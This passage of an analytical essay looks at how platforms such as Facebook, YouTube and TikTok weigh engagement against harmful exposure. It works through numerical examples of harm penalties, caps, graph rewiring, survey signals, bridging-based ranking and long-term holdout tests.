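A third fix was to reduce the weight Facebook gave to angry-face reactions. The company had originally counted each one as five likes, and it lowered this to four in 2018. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

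| Proposed change | Effect on use, according to internal documents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove extra credit for long reshare chains, political and health posts | No figure reported | Adopted in 2020 |
| Remove it for other topics | Possible loss of interactions | Not adopted at the time |
| Strongly demote posts "bad for the world" | Fewer visits | Replaced with a weaker version |
| Give angry reactions no weight | None detected | Adopted in 2020 |

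The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 on a Facebook proposal called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the influence of extremely active users, who tended to be more partisan. Policy staff objected that it would also penalise harmless enthusiasts. Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%.

This record suggests that Facebook readily accepted safety changes that had little effect on visits or interactions, and demanded much more from those that reduced either. In the formal models' terms, its harm penalty for legal but divisive posts seems to have been small but above zero. Nobody outside Facebook can say how small, because the reports don't give the number of visits lost together with the number of harmful views prevented.

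The angry-face case also shows that an assumed trade-off may not exist. Staff argued for years over a weight that turned out to have no detectable value to the company.

Zuckerberg responded to the general charge in October 2021, writing that advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content and that Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on the site. The company had reported that showing fewer viral videos reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or about 5%, by the end of 2017. That is roughly two minutes a day for each of the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily.

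This sacrifice of watch time was larger than most of the losses in the field experiments. But Facebook gave up passive viewing to get more comments and posts, which it considered more important for its future. People also pass fewer advertisements while watching a video than while scrolling through posts, so the lost minutes may have been among its least profitable. The 2018 decision therefore doesn't show that Facebook would accept fewer comments and posts, and the 2020 meeting suggests that it was reluctant to.

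### YouTube and borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, while still allowing them on the site. Its examples were false miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. YouTube estimated that the policy would affect less than 1% of its videos. It used human evaluators' ratings of a sample to train software to identify other videos to demote. People could still find the videos through search or subscriptions.

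In December 2019, YouTube reported that, after more than 30 changes, the time Americans spent watching borderline videos through recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. This figure covers only one route to the videos. Suppose Americans had watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 40 from such recommendations and 60 from subscriptions, searches and outside links. A 70% cut would remove 28 of the 40 hours, so total viewing would fall by 28%, provided nobody switched to another route. YouTube didn't publish the number of hours it started with, or enough detail for outsiders to check which videos it had counted.

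YouTube also didn't publish how the 2019 policy affected total watch time. The closest figure comes from a September 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with when it placed no limits on them. Goodrow wrote that most viewers didn't want borderline videos recommended to them, and that YouTube had no evidence that such videos were more engaging on average.

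YouTube's 0.5% gain from demoting tabloid-style videos conflicts with the borderline curve that Zuckerberg described at Facebook. The two companies may have been measuring different things. Tabloid-style videos resemble the low-quality material that platforms often gain from demoting, but a well-made conspiracy film might hold its audience for an hour and bring them back the next day. The gain is therefore believable for tabloid videos but weak evidence about other borderline material, and YouTube chose which result to publish.

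### How the evidence reaches the public

Whistleblowers and lawyers look for documents in which somebody objected to a decision, while companies publicise decisions that went well. Suppose a company tests 100 safety changes, adopts 95 and rejects five because they reduce use. A leak about the ten most disputed changes might include all five rejections, leading readers to think the company rejects half of such changes. A blog post about three successes would suggest that it rejects none. Even the true figure of 5% could mislead, because the five rejected changes might have prevented more harm than the other 95 combined.

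In October 2024, a clerical error in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok let anyone read blacked-out passages by copying them into another document (Michigan Public, 2024). NPR reported from those passages that TikTok had tested a tool for limiting teenagers' screen time and found that it reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Internally, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders know both the measured effect of a TikTok safety feature and how the company defined success.

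Lawsuits also discourage companies from explaining themselves. In the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that TikTok had withdrawn from a public meeting on national security because of its child-safety litigation. TikTok had been no more forthcoming before the recent trials. In May 2023, two months after its staff reviewed the teenager's account, it sent Congress written answers about suicides among its users that left out the holdout test.

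## Ranking on other signals and what it costs

A platform can keep ranking by engagement and still show less harmful content. It can lower the scores of harmful posts, limit how many appear in a feed, ask people what they want to see, or favour posts that opposing groups both approve of. Such a change often reduces viewing time immediately, and the company may wait months for any benefit.

### A penalty or a cap

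Write E for the engagement a ranking produces and H for its harmful exposure. With a harm penalty of λ, the platform chooses the ranking with the highest value of

E − λ·H

With a cap, it chooses the ranking with the most engagement among those that satisfy

H ≤ c

Suppose Ana's app can give her any of three feeds and measures engagement in minutes.

| Feed | Minutes (E) | Harmful views (H) | E − 0.3H | E − H | E − 2H |
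|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60 | 10 | 57 | 50 | 40 |
| Lightly filtered | 57 | 4 | 55.8 | 53 | 49 |
| Strictly filtered | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The unfiltered feed is the best option with a penalty of 0.3 minutes per harmful view. The lightly filtered feed is best if the penalty is 1 minute or if harmful views are capped at four.

Any feed that ranks first under a penalty on harmful views also ranks first under a cap set at its own number of harmful views. If another feed had kept Ana watching for longer with no more harmful views, its penalised score would have been higher too.

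The reverse can fail. If the lightly filtered feed held Ana for only 52 minutes, a cap of four would still select it, but no penalty would. Below a penalty of 1 the unfiltered feed wins, above 1 the strict feed wins, and at exactly 1 they tie at 50 while the lightly filtered feed scores 48. The two methods become equivalent again if the app can mix feeds freely, because every cap it can meet then has a matching penalty. Showing the unfiltered feed on 40% of days and the strict one on the rest averages 54 minutes and four harmful views, which is two minutes more than the lightly filtered feed with the same number of harmful views. At a penalty of 1, this mixture also scores 50, so it ties with the unfiltered and strict feeds.

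The penalty and the cap pick the same feed only while the supply of videos stays the same. If new brawl videos stretched the unfiltered feed in the table to 75 minutes, a penalty of 1 would give that feed the highest score, 65, and Ana's harmful views would rise from four to ten. A cap of four would keep her on the lightly filtered feed, but the platform would give up 18 minutes of watch time instead of 3. A regulator would probably prefer the cap because it limits the harm. A company would probably prefer the penalty because it limits how much watch time the company gives up for each harmful view it prevents.

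A cap on average exposure can also leave the worst feeds unchanged. If the limit is 4% of all views, a platform could meet it while one user in 25 saw only harmful videos. Some engineers have therefore focused on the most exposed users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a change to YouTube's recommender meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

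A limit on runs of similar videos works per person too, and nobody has to judge any single video harmful. But it can reduce watch time substantially. When Ana was watching sad videos for 30 seconds each and others for 10, she would have spent 600 seconds on a batch of 20 sad videos. With at most five sad videos per batch, she would have spent 300. Applying the limit only to sensitive themes would still let people watch 20 football videos in a row, but somebody would have to choose the themes.

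### Replacing 100 recommendations

In *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023) present Gamine, an algorithm that minimises exposure to harmful content while keeping recommendations almost as relevant as before.

The method works on a network in which each video links to the few videos recommended after it. A simulated viewer starts at some video, follows links at random, and has a fixed chance of stopping after each video. If that chance is 5%, the viewer watches 20 videos on average. Every video has a harm score between 0 and 1, and the viewer's exposure is the sum of the scores of all the videos watched.

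Gamine looks for a link from video i to video j that it can replace with a link from i to a different video, k. The replacement reduces total exposure by

Δ = V·p·(Xⱼ − Xₖ) / ρ

Here V is the expected number of visits to i, p is the chance that a viewer at i follows the link, and Xⱼ and Xₖ are the exposures of viewers who start at j and k. The last term, ρ, corrects for viewers who return to i.

Suppose a video gets 1,000 visits and a fifth of its viewers follow a link to a video of a brawl, after which their exposure averages 5. Replacing the brawl with a video that leads to an exposure of 1 removes about 1,000 × 0.2 × 4 = 800 units of exposure. On a video with ten visits, the same replacement would remove 8. Gamine uses the numerator of the formula to find the most promising replacements, calculates the full value for those few, makes the best one, and repeats the process.

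In a YouTube network of 40,415 videos, Gamine halved the expected exposure to harmful content by replacing 100 of about 202,000 recommendations, or about one in 2,000. The relevance of any video's recommendations, measured by a standard score for ranked lists, fell by at most 5%. These few changes had a large effect because some very popular videos led directly to harmful ones. Gamine was much less effective on a network of news articles, where traffic was less concentrated and harmful and harmless articles were more closely linked.

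This was a simulation with no real viewers. Coupette and colleagues assumed that the replacement would attract exactly as many clicks as the video it replaced, but some real viewers would ignore it and look for the original. The simulation also starts equally often from every video, which the researchers concede is unrealistic for many applications, and the YouTube data came from channels that other researchers had selected to study radicalisation. The 5% figure is a calculated loss of relevance, so a company can't use it to predict how much watch time it would lose. Still, the result suggests that checking the recommendations that follow the most-visited videos would be an easy first step.

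### When recommendations change tastes

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* describes a case in which perfect filtering does not end the problem, even though the platform never recommends anything harmful.

In the model, the user either accepts a recommendation, with probability p, or goes off and chooses from everything that exists, including harmful material elsewhere on the internet. If h is the harmful share of those independent choices, the platform's objective is

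p − λ·(1 − p)·h = p·(1 + λh) − λh

When tastes are fixed, h is fixed too, and the right-hand side rises with p for any λ. The penalty therefore doesn't change what the platform should recommend. It should still recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, because a user who accepts a recommendation isn't looking for something worse.

Tastes may change. Suppose Ana's app never shows her brawls but can offer her either boxing or plumbing videos, and that watching a lot of boxing gradually gives her a taste for brawls.

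| | Boxing | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana accepts | 80% | 70% |
| Harmful share of her own choices at first | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a harmful choice at first | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful share once her tastes settle | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a harmful choice once they settle | 6% | 3% |

With a penalty of 10, boxing looks better at first (0.6 against 0.4) but ends up worse (0.2 against 0.4).

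An engineer might try to fix this by alternately working out where Ana's tastes settle under the current recommendations and finding the best recommendations for those tastes. The app starts with boxing, and the harmful share reaches 30%. If that share is treated as fixed, boxing still comes out best because it keeps her from choosing for herself, so the app never recommends plumbing. The paper proves that the loss from this method can be as large as you like. A better method has to calculate how each change in the recommendations would shift her tastes.

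The researchers tried such a method on film data, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in a category such as violence or nudity. For action films, the chance of a harmful choice was 5.5% with the better method and 7.0% with the alternating one, and users also accepted more recommendations (81% against 77%). For fantasy films, the two methods did about equally well. The users' starting tastes came from real ratings, but a formula determined how those tastes changed afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether people who watch boxing drift towards brawls.

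### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A recommender can also learn the wrong thing from a safety measure. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

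From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group.

| Treated group compared with control group | Campaign week | Afterwards |
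|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% a week for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% a week for six weeks, then no clear effect |

These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. If only the people who saw one reacted, their late-night use rose by about 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one short video. The standard errors don't account for how similar a person's use is from day to day, but correcting for that wouldn't eliminate a difference this large.

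Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. The reminder showed them a celebrity, they responded, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes. Over the next eight weeks, the treated group's feeds contained relatively more games, anime and sports, and fewer books and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change.

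The rise in use is much better established than its explanation. Nobody outside the company could observe the algorithm updating. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had learned about celebrities. Users also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but they can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app. A cleaner test would show reminders to two groups and keep one group's responses out of the training data.

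Whatever the mechanism, a platform that had counted only how many reminders it delivered would have called the campaign a success.

### Asking people directly

The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want, and surveys are one way to find that out. A platform asks a random sample of users questions about particular items, such as whether a post was worth their time. It then trains software to predict everyone else's answers and adds those predictions to the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 18 people from industry and research. Five of the seven platforms represented at the workshop already used such predictions.

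In the earlier example with Ana's replies, the quarrel video scored 0.70 and the repair guide 0.58. Suppose 40% of people like her would say the quarrel was worth their time, and 90% would say the same of the guide. If the app adds these shares to the scores with a weight of 0.3, the quarrel gains 0.12 and the guide gains 0.27, which puts the guide ahead, 0.85 to 0.82.

But the app has to predict those percentages. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and predictions that weak tend to cluster near the average. If the app predicted 60% for the quarrel and 70% for the guide, it would need a weight above 1.2 to put the guide first.

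Weak predictions can still help across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of such a link.

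Survey results depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. They also rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered one unfavourable option and four favourable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

A random survey is harder for users to manipulate than a feedback button, because they can't volunteer to answer it. A 2019 study found that some people on Twitter reported posts to help themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much such signals count. Creators could still learn what the software associates with good survey answers and copy it, much as they do with engagement.

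The company can also game a survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey results partly reflected judgments Facebook had already made.

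### Approval across divided groups

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of one political group and 10% of the other like a furious post, while 50% of each group like a calmer one. Average approval is 50% for both posts. If the platform multiplies the two groups' approval rates instead, the furious post gets 0.09 and the calmer one 0.25.

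Twitter built a version of bridging into Community Notes, which uses it to decide which user-written corrections to display. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those popular with one side, and involved less engagement with bullying. Platforms have rarely used bridging to rank whole feeds, according to Moehring and colleagues.

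The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues is the most useful test. Across its five alternative rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The two rankings with clear effects on polarisation were one that promoted compassion and reasoning and demoted insults, and one that added news.

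One ranking tested cross-party approval directly by replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and engaging. Its effect on polarisation was in the intended direction but could have been chance. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit didn't clearly change, and time spent on X fell, although the other four rankings seemed to raise it. On this evidence, bridging in the strict sense reduced time spent on X and had little benefit that the researchers could detect. However, many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 stayed long enough to be counted, and the last survey drew only 3,739 responses.

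Bridging may also rank harmful content highly if both sides enjoy it, as they might with brawls or extreme diet videos. A small minority's complaint about how the majority treats it might rank low, because 90% of the minority but only 20% of everyone else approve of it. Ranking by stated preference can narrow the feed in a different way, since Milli and colleagues' version showed people fewer posts from the other political side.

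### Losing views now and keeping users later

A quality score rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example by marking it as clickbait or copied material. People at the 2024 workshop often found that higher-quality items had lower predicted engagement. They also generally believed that giving weight to quality made users more likely to keep coming back.

The best public evidence comes from a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

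YouTube saw the same reversal, but from a loss to a gain, when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the holdout group's by three months. This may be the same test that YouTube's Cristos Goodrow later summarised as a 0.5% gain. If so, his summary left out the initial drop. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

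Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. *Evaluating for the long term* puts the half-life of ranking effects on daily users at around a month, meaning that about half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If a quality demotion immediately reduced use by 0.5% and gradually added 1% through more frequent visits at that rate, a two-week test would show a decline, even though use would eventually be 0.5% higher than before the change.

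| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Gain so far | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.50% | +0.29% | −0.21% |
| One month | −0.50% | +0.50% | 0 |
| Three months | −0.50% | +0.88% | +0.38% |

A company that decided after two weeks would reject a change that was going to make it money.

Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously run holdout tests lasting at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor check them. These tests would catch most slow effects, but they would also withhold some improvements from some people for a year, which is what got TikTok into trouble. The former TikTok safety leader suggested leaving the most dangerous material out of such tests, but a company would then learn less about what it gives up by protecting people from that material.

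It is doubtful how far the long-run argument applies to harmful content. In Facebook's experiment, the ranking terms with the biggest effect targeted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, which are low-quality but not sensitive. Stray and colleagues' rankings were still reducing viewing time on Facebook after six months. Platforms will probably profit from demoting junk and keep losing by demoting hate, but no published test has followed the effects of demoting hate for two years.

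Adding quality to an engagement ranking reduces usage much less than dropping engagement altogether. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Contributors to Lawfare with long experience of large platforms argue that companies already look beyond engagement because they want to last. That seems right, if incomplete, and it means current feeds probably already include some of the easy gains from quality scores.

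### What creators lose

Changing the ranking also affects how much creators produce. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who stick to their subject and decide only how often to post.

Suppose two creators each post once a week and compete for Ana's attention. If the app picks between their posts at random, a creator who doubles their output raises their share of her views from 50% to 67%. If the app knows that she prefers the first creator and favours each of that creator's posts nine to one, doubling output raises the first creator's share from 90% to 95%, or the second's from 10% to 18%. These gains are smaller, so both creators have less reason to post more. In the model, more exact matching pleases users immediately but reduces the supply of new content, while a little more randomness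 increases the supply but pleases users less in the short term.

A quality rule that sent most views to a few trusted publishers might discourage everyone else in the same way. Whether that is a loss depends on what they were making, but the model does not include harmful content.

### Who decides what is good

All of these methods need a definition of harm or quality, and small changes in that definition can affect how well they work. Coupette and colleagues compared Gamine with an older method that treats every video as either harmful or harmless. The older method worked on the YouTube data under one set of labels, but couldn't improve the network once anti-feminist channels also counted as harmful. Gamine is less sensitive to such changes, but it will reduce exposure to whatever its operator labels as harmful. Coupette and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use it against a political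 view or a minority, and they recommend auditing the harm scores before and during use.

Moehring and colleagues would rather let users choose between several rankings, at least one of which must serve their long-term interests. That answers the objection in principle, but most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts, so whoever sets the default will be choosing for many people. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, with the option to restore them, 35% left them hidden.
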